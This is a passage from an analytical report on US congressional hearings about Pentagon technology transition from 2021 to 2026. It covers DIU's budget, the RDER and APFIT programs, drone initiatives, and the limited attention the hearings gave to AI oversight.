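Langevin, who had visited DIU the week before the House hearing, asked why it struggled to get support from senior leaders. Shyu said she supported it "100 percent" and had recently spent a whole day there. She acknowledged that its staff were "a little frustrated" by the 2022 budget cut, which she attributed to the previous administration.

Moulton answered that the Pentagon's spending did not match this. He said that the request for 2023 was flat compared with 2021, a cut of about 10 percent after inflation. Shyu agreed with the arithmetic but said that she had arrived on 29 July 2021, when the budget had been "pretty much baked" for two weeks. She said her first real chance to influence it would be fiscal year 2024, and she promised "a much stronger request."

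Reporters gave two sets of figures for DIU's budget. According to Reilly (2022), in *Vaunted Defense Innovation Unit nearing inflection point*, DIU had $103 million in 2021 and $79.3 million in 2022, and the Pentagon asked for $89.4 million for 2023. These figures match the $10 million increase that Shyu mentioned. C4ISRNET's *Pentagon innovation chief pledges support for DIU following director's departure* (2022) gives a request of $43.9 million, after a $7 million cut in 2022 and a $16 million increase. The smaller figures probably cover only part of DIU's budget. If Reilly's totals are right, Moulton was too kind to the Pentagon, since the request was 13 percent below the 2021 level even before inflation.

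Shyu's excuse was partly fair, because the planning delay she had blamed for shutting out small companies now constrained her too, as chief technology officer. But the request did not go to Congress until the following spring, and it included money for 32 projects under the new Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve (RDER). The Army's share alone was over $100 million, more than DIU's entire request. The Pentagon may have planned some of this before Shyu arrived, but it had evidently found money for a new program that its leaders wanted.

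Moulton wanted a tenfold increase, which a bipartisan House task force had recommended in 2020. Shyu had not heard of the task force's report. She replied that DIU was not the only organization bringing in commercial technology, and cited an Army office with about $46 million. Mike O'Hanlon, a defense analyst at the Brookings Institution, told Reilly that the tenfold figure seemed "more of a sweeping wave of the arm than an analytical result," and that expanding DIU might miss the point of having a small incubator.

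In June 2022 the House version of the defense authorization act included $81 million for DIU, about double the lower figure given for the Pentagon's request, according to Nextgov's *Spotlight on innovation in the 2023 defense policy bill* (2022). A year later, House appropriators proposed a tenfold increase to over $1 billion, while their Senate counterparts were reluctant to start large new innovation efforts (Thomas, *Appropriators Square Off Over Defense Innovation Reform*, 2023).

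### Brown's account

Shortly before the House hearing, Brown gave his side in a Breaking Defense interview, *Outgoing DIU head 'frustrated… we're not supported' more by big Pentagon* (2022). He described "benign neglect" by senior officials who praised commercial technology in speeches but overlooked DIU's budget because it was so small. DIU had also lost staff positions to other offices, and he had not met Hicks in person for over a year. He did not put all the blame on Shyu or her colleagues, saying it had been "the same thing" under President Trump and that Griffin, Shyu's predecessor, had not been a big supporter financially.

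A Pentagon spokesman replied that Brown met regularly with Shyu, who met regularly with Hicks, and that this was normal in a large organization. His reply reasonably answers the complaint about meetings but does not explain the budget.

When Representative Jim Banks asked why Brown was leaving, Shyu said that his four-year term was ending, that she could extend it by only one year, and that she preferred someone who could stay through her own term and into the next administration. This fits Brown's account, since he also thought one more year was too short to achieve much. But Shyu did not cite his frustration, which came up only indirectly when she said that a successor with experience in both business and government could speed up adoption "rather than just being extremely frustrated by the bureaucracy internally."

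Shyu thought DIU's biggest challenge was a lack of "pull" from the services' acquisition offices, which had to put DIU's prototypes into production. Brown's own figures support her view. He told senators that DIU counted a project as a success only if the prototype worked, a production contract was in place and the budget was "lined up." By that standard, 45 percent succeeded. Another 25 to 30 percent had trouble getting the right kind of money at the right time, sometimes after the prototype had worked. A larger DIU budget would pay for more prototypes, but many would still stall before production.

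Creating that pull was difficult for Shyu because the acquisition offices did not report to her. Senator Tim Kaine asked whether splitting research from acquisition had helped innovation. She said the split had "pros and cons". It gave her more time for research, but she had to "link arms" with the acquisition office or risk creating an island of science that never reached the troops. Kaine asked for a project where this cooperation was working, but she could not name one because the Senate had not yet confirmed William LaPlante, the nominee to run acquisition.

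Brown proposed something more radical, a "capability of record." The Pentagon would have a permanent budget for small drones in general and a dedicated office to buy them, instead of a program of record for one model. The office could switch to a better drone without waiting two or three years for a new budget line. Brown also wanted to stop writing detailed requirements for products that companies already sold. This approach would suit commercial AI, which changes faster than the budget does, but Congress would have to approve money without knowing which product the money would buy.

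After the House hearing, Representative Joseph Morelle asked Shyu in writing whether she agreed with Brown. She replied that DIU's scanning of new technology was important and that her office was trying several ways to speed up adoption. But she said many of the capabilities the military needed most would never have a commercial market. She did not say whether she supported a capability of record.

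## The 2023 and 2024 hearings: joint experiments, China and getting technology fielded

On 23 March 2023 Shyu returned to the House subcommittee, this time with LaPlante, whom the Senate had since confirmed to run acquisition. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, chaired the hearing. Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, was the senior Democrat, though Elissa Slotkin stood in for him at the start. In February 2024 Shyu and LaPlante testified before the full committee with Doug Beck, the new director of DIU, on how to get technology to the troops fast enough to stay ahead of China.

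### A sixteen-year purchase

Gallagher opened the 2023 hearing with a chart showing the history of one purchase. In 2007 American troops in the Middle East received a small number of commercial systems that successfully protected them from roadside bombs. The armed services then took six years to write a requirement (a formal statement that they needed the system) and five more to plan and budget for it. DIU completed a prototype in two years, contracting took another three, and the first regular deliveries came in late 2022 and early 2023.

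The prototype took only two of those sixteen years, so building it faster would have made little difference. The case also complicates Shyu's point in 2021 that some prototypes stall because no service has stated a need for them. The troops plainly needed this product, but the services took six years to state that need.

LaPlante did not know the case, but he inferred that the department had been unable to decide whether it wanted the system. He compared buying a weapon to having a house built, which requires a family to agree on what it wants, have the money in the right year and have a builder ready. In the Pentagon, he said, the three are usually settled together only by the deputy secretary or the secretary. When he was the Air Force's acquisition chief, though, the office developing the B-21 bomber could settle all three in four days by going straight to the service's leaders. He was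 trying something similar on about 15 projects. Slotkin suggested "exploding deadlines," under which a project would lose its place if nobody could agree on the requirement within six months. LaPlante said that was possible.

The members gave very different estimates of how long the Pentagon normally took to field technology. Slotkin had heard that it took three years to get from concept to fielding, compared with one year in China, and asked the witnesses to correct her if she was wrong. Gallagher put the American average at between 9 and 26 years, and neither witness corrected either member.

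### How a prototype went through RDER

Gallagher asked Shyu what share of her budget would produce something usable within two to five years, since China might invade Taiwan in the next two or three. She said the department was doing "a lot in the short term" and described RDER, the fund for joint experiments, but did not give a share. Her answer and her two written statements describe a process with roughly these steps:

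1. The Joint Staff, which plans for the armed forces as a whole, identifies what they would need in a war against a capable enemy. Examples include moving supplies under attack and coordinating fire between the services.
2. Shyu's office asks the services for prototypes they are already developing that could meet those needs. By 2024 it was also looking for prototypes from industry.
3. Her staff gather the requirements, run computer simulations and plan what the experiment should measure.
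4. Troops try the prototype in a joint experiment, and engineers change it in response to their comments.
5. The staff assess its military usefulness and draw up a plan for a service to take it over. The results go to senior bodies such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Council.
6. If the services and the commands that would fight the war want the product, LaPlante's office helps them buy it quickly.

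In 2024, Shyu used the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), an unmanned boat, as her example. RDER worked with the Navy and the small-business research program to develop equipment that bolts onto the boat, and then judged the boat ready for wider production. A separate fund gave the boat's maker, the Maritime Applied Physics Center in Maryland, $14.2 million. According to Shyu, the company went from one manual production line to eight automated ones and delivered the boat two years sooner.

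This was a good result, but the GARC was the only RDER product Shyu named as moving into production. Other programs also contributed to the boat, so it is hard to say how much credit RDER deserves. Shyu wrote that RDER sped up the transition of important technologies by two to four years, but she did not explain how she measured this. She claimed the same two to four years for the fund that paid for the production lines, so the two claims may partly count the same time saved.

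Shyu also did not give RDER's budget in either statement. The 2023 request included 32 projects, so one boat is little evidence that the money was well spent.

RDER started from a military need, so of the causes of delay Shyu had named in 2021, it dealt best with prototypes that nobody had asked for. But the need came from the Joint Staff, while a service, which might have other priorities, had to pay for production. RDER could also reassure cautious program managers with test results, although it did not change their incentives.

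RDER, like the flexible fund Shyu had proposed in 2021, did little to shorten the services' two-year wait for money. The program was also slow to start. Shyu's office set it up in the summer of 2021, and in March 2023 Shyu (2023) wrote that the first experiments would begin late that spring.

Congress caused some of the delay. When it fails to pass a budget on time, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which holds spending at the previous year's level and prevents new projects from starting. This can easily add a six-month delay to an experiment meant to save two years. In March 2024, with that year's budget still unfinished, Shyu complained that this happened every year and that by the time it ended "half the year's gone," Breaking Defense (2024) reported.

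### Paying for production

The fund that helped the GARC's maker is called Accelerate the Procurement and Fielding of Innovative Technologies (APFIT). It pays small companies, and others new to defense work, to make a first batch of a product. Because it pays for production, it addresses the valley of death more directly than RDER does. Shyu said in March 2023 that it had saved ten companies two years each. By February 2024 it had provided $250 million for 21 projects, or about $12 million each, including mine-detecting sensors for underwater drones and antennas that resist jamming. A military service still has to budget for production after the first batch.

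Shyu also wanted to lend money to suppliers. She told Khanna that several companies had come to her with working prototypes but lacked the equipment to produce them in quantity. Banks and investors might hesitate to pay for a factory, and Shyu worried that the money might come from China instead. The new Office of Strategic Capital had a little over $100 million to start with but lacked the legal authority to guarantee loans. Shyu's model was the Department of Energy, which had lent Tesla more than $400 million to increase production and was repaid in three years.

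Khanna, who described himself as "the guy who votes against every higher defense budget," was enthusiastic and thought the idea would win broad support. Congress included the authority in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, but in February 2024 the office still needed an appropriation to use it.

The comparison with Tesla was imperfect because Tesla could repay its loan by selling cars to the public, while a company whose only likely customer is the Pentagon needs an order before it can repay anything. LaPlante made a similar point about an aircraft company that he and Shyu had met that day. It had private money and a plan to build hundreds of aircraft within three years, and it wanted the Pentagon to commit to buying some of them.

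Representative Dale Strong of Alabama asked how many research and development programs had failed to transition in the previous five years. Shyu answered, "I don't have that data." She was still working out how to count transitions, since a technology might become a program of record, go on sale commercially or end up as software in an existing weapon. This was a reasonable difficulty, but she had been in office for 20 months and had made the valley of death one of her main subjects. Without a failure rate, neither she nor Congress could tell whether RDER or APFIT was improving it.

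Her 2024 statement gave more figures, but not the missing rate. The Pentagon committed $2 billion to small-business research awards in fiscal year 2022, and the next year such companies received over $950 million in follow-on research and development contracts from other sources. These amounts do not show that about half the projects succeeded, because the follow-on contracts may have gone to companies whose first awards came years earlier. Shyu called such contracts a "crucial, though incomplete" measure.

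Khanna also asked both witnesses what else Congress could do through legislation. Shyu said she would like to bring a list. According to the House Armed Services Committee's printed record, LaPlante sent five proposals, and Shyu's answer was not available when the transcript went to press. Two of LaPlante's proposals would have helped with delays Shyu had complained about. He wanted Congress to let the Pentagon move larger sums between programs without special permission, and to let the Air Force start certain projects during a continuing resolution.

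### The missing strategy and the competition with China

Shyu told the subcommittee in 2023 that the President's budget funded a new National Defense Science and Technology Strategy, but the strategy was only "soon to be released," so members had to judge the budget without seeing the plan it was supposed to carry out. In her summary, the department would concentrate on what the services needed to fight together, field it quickly and in quantity, and look after its people, laboratories and basic research. This did not help members much, because hardly anyone would object to these aims and she did not identify what the Pentagon should give up.

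The strategy, released later in 2023, divided the valley of death into three gaps, from laboratory to prototype, from prototype to product, and from product to large-scale production. In her 2024 statement, Shyu assigned small-business awards and a DARPA program that trains researchers as entrepreneurs to the first gap, RDER to the second, and Replicator, a new program to field large numbers of cheap drones, to the third. The DARPA program had helped more than 50 research teams raise $675 million privately. The division makes it easier to see how a program can meet its own goal without delivering anything to the troops, if no one pays for the next stage.

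Khanna asked why the 2024 request cut science and technology funding by 20 percent. Shyu replied that the budget had risen compared with the previous presidential request. For example, if the administration asks for $80, Congress provides $105, and the administration then asks for $84, the request has risen by 5 percent, but researchers would get 20 percent less than before. Khanna did not pursue the point. Shyu was more forthcoming about laboratories, saying that the Naval Research Laboratory in particular had "crumbling buildings." She had created a $25 million fund for laboratories and was asking for $92 million for laboratories and test sites, under 2 percent of the backlog that Langevin had described in 2022.

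Shyu was more confident about China than she had been as a nominee. She now said that the United States had an "undeniable advantage" over any potential adversary and that China had tried to catch up but had "not succeeded." She offered no more evidence for this than for her gloomier view in 2021. She was less confident about test equipment. According to Federal Times, she told reporters in late 2023 that China spent "an enormous amount of money" on it and that the United States had a shortfall.

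Gallagher also asked about explosives and propellants, and Shyu described research on 3D-printed explosives and on better ways to make propellant. Gallagher later said the United States had invented a powerful explosive called CL-20 in the 1970s or 1980s but still relied largely on explosives from the 1940s, while China had stolen the basic components of CL-20 and was using it. LaPlante was not sure about CL-20, but said that 155-millimeter artillery shells would switch to newer materials the next year. Gallagher wanted one senior official to wake up every day thinking about the problem, and LaPlante said that he and Shyu would gladly take that up.

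### What Shyu said about AI and autonomy

AI barely came up in the public part of the 2023 hearing. Khanna mentioned "modern advances in AI" once, while praising the Pentagon's record of innovation, and nobody asked about it. When Strong asked about laser research, Shyu said directed energy had been her "number one priority."

Her written statement for that hearing has one sentence about AI in use, a reference to new tools to "help extend U.S. dominance in undersea warfare." She did not say what the tools did or how anyone had tested them. She also said Howard University would lead a group of historically Black universities in research on tactical autonomy for the Air Force. The budget would invest in all 14 critical technology areas, but she described only quantum science, wireless networks and microelectronics. She gave no funding figure for AI, and her examples of better testing were in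 hypersonics and directed energy.

She said more in 2024, mostly about unmanned vehicles. Besides the GARC, she described plans for Australia, Britain and the United States to experiment with connected autonomous vehicles "from the sea floor to the stratosphere," starting in Australia that year. She also said that about 70 percent of DARPA's roughly 250 programs, or about 175, were using or advancing AI "in some fashion." That phrase could cover both a new kind of AI and an ordinary project that uses AI to sort its data. Trusted AI and autonomy, space technology, and sensing and cyber together made up 58 percent of the small-business contracts awarded in 2023, but she did not give AI's share separately.

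Shyu could have used the evidence that RDER gathered for each prototype to discuss trust. She wrote that RDER had assessed the GARC's readiness and how well it fitted the Pentagon's plans for joint warfare, but she did not say how often the boat's software made mistakes or how it behaved when an enemy tried to deceive it. She also did not say in either statement whether the department's testing had improved since 2021, when she had considered it unready for autonomous systems.

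She also did not mention the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in either year, though the department had revised them in January 2023. The rules require weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. They were relevant to a test she described in 2024, in which an unmanned boat launched South Korean guided rockets that hit several moving targets. Shyu called the rockets "fire and forget," meaning they need no guidance from the operator after launch. A person may well have chosen the targets and ordered the launch, but she did not say so.

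The sharpest criticism of the Pentagon's drone plans came at an October 2023 subcommittee hearing where Shyu was not a witness. That August, Deputy Secretary Hicks had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's larger numbers. At the hearing, Gallagher asked, "What is Replicator and can it work?" and complained that nearly two months after the announcement, Congress, industry and the public still had no details. Outside experts at the hearing worried about how the Pentagon would fund and run the program, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

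Shyu answered only part of this in her 2024 statement. She said that DIU led Replicator and that it would increase production of systems whose usefulness RDER had already assessed. But she did not say how many drones the Pentagon had bought, what they cost or whether the program was on schedule.

The committee was still unhappy when it held a hearing in Silicon Valley in September 2024. Its chairman, Mike Rogers, said members had heard for years about the "glacial pace of acquisitions" and found it "immensely frustrating," MeriTalk reported.

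### RDER and DIU by 2026

RDER had lost its prominence by the time Emil Michael, who then held Shyu's old post, testified before the House subcommittee on 14 May 2026. Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, did not mention it and described joint experiments as part of a different program, the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity, which also runs simulations and works with industry. That program's purpose is close to RDER's, so the idea seems to have continued under another name.

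Shyu's financial programs did better. APFIT had awarded more than $1 billion by then, over $800 million of it in the previous year. The Office of Strategic Capital had more than $200 billion in lending authority and had made over $2 billion in loans and conditional commitments in a year. Michael's examples were rare earths, magnets and metal refining, which are important but quite different from the small companies with prototypes that Shyu had described to Khanna.

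DIU gained a larger role but no longer reported directly to the Secretary. Beck was still its director in May 2025, when House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *CITI Hearing* listed him as a witness. His successor, Owen West, was seven weeks into the job when he testified with Michael a year later. West said that DIU kept its operational independence under Michael and had not slowed down.

West's main example was Drone Dominance, a program in which companies compete to sell the Pentagon armed drones. Military operators fly the drones after as little as two hours of preparation, and the Pentagon has committed $1.1 billion in advance to buying the ones that work. Of the 25 finalists, 23 were start-ups or new to defense work. Shyu had said in 2022 that DIU's biggest problem was a lack of demand from the offices that buy equipment, and an advance commitment addresses that problem directly.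 But the program was still young, and West said that DIU had to do better at getting the services to adopt and fund its prototypes.

Rev's transcript *Military Innovation Hearing* shows that the subcommittee asked Michael and his colleagues far more about AI than it had asked Shyu in 2023. Khanna asked about Michael's shares in Elon Musk's company xAI, which had a $200 million Pentagon contract. Michael said that he had made about 500 percent on them, that the AI office had signed the contract before the office came under him, and that he had stayed out of all xAI matters until he sold. Khanna said he was satisfied. Representative John McGuire asked about giving staff access to several language models at every level of secrecy, and Cameron Stanley, the CDAO, said this was under way. Representative Sara Jacobs pointed out that Directive 3000.09 covers individual weapons but not software such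 as the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find targets. She asked what ensured human responsibility for the use of such software. Stanley, who had told members that Maven supported strikes on more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, replied that older rules on lethal force already applied. Michael would not promise that the directive would stay the same, but said he was not involved in any change. When Jacobs asked about harm to civilians, Stanley said that other offices were responsible for reducing it, but that his own considered the risk "every day."
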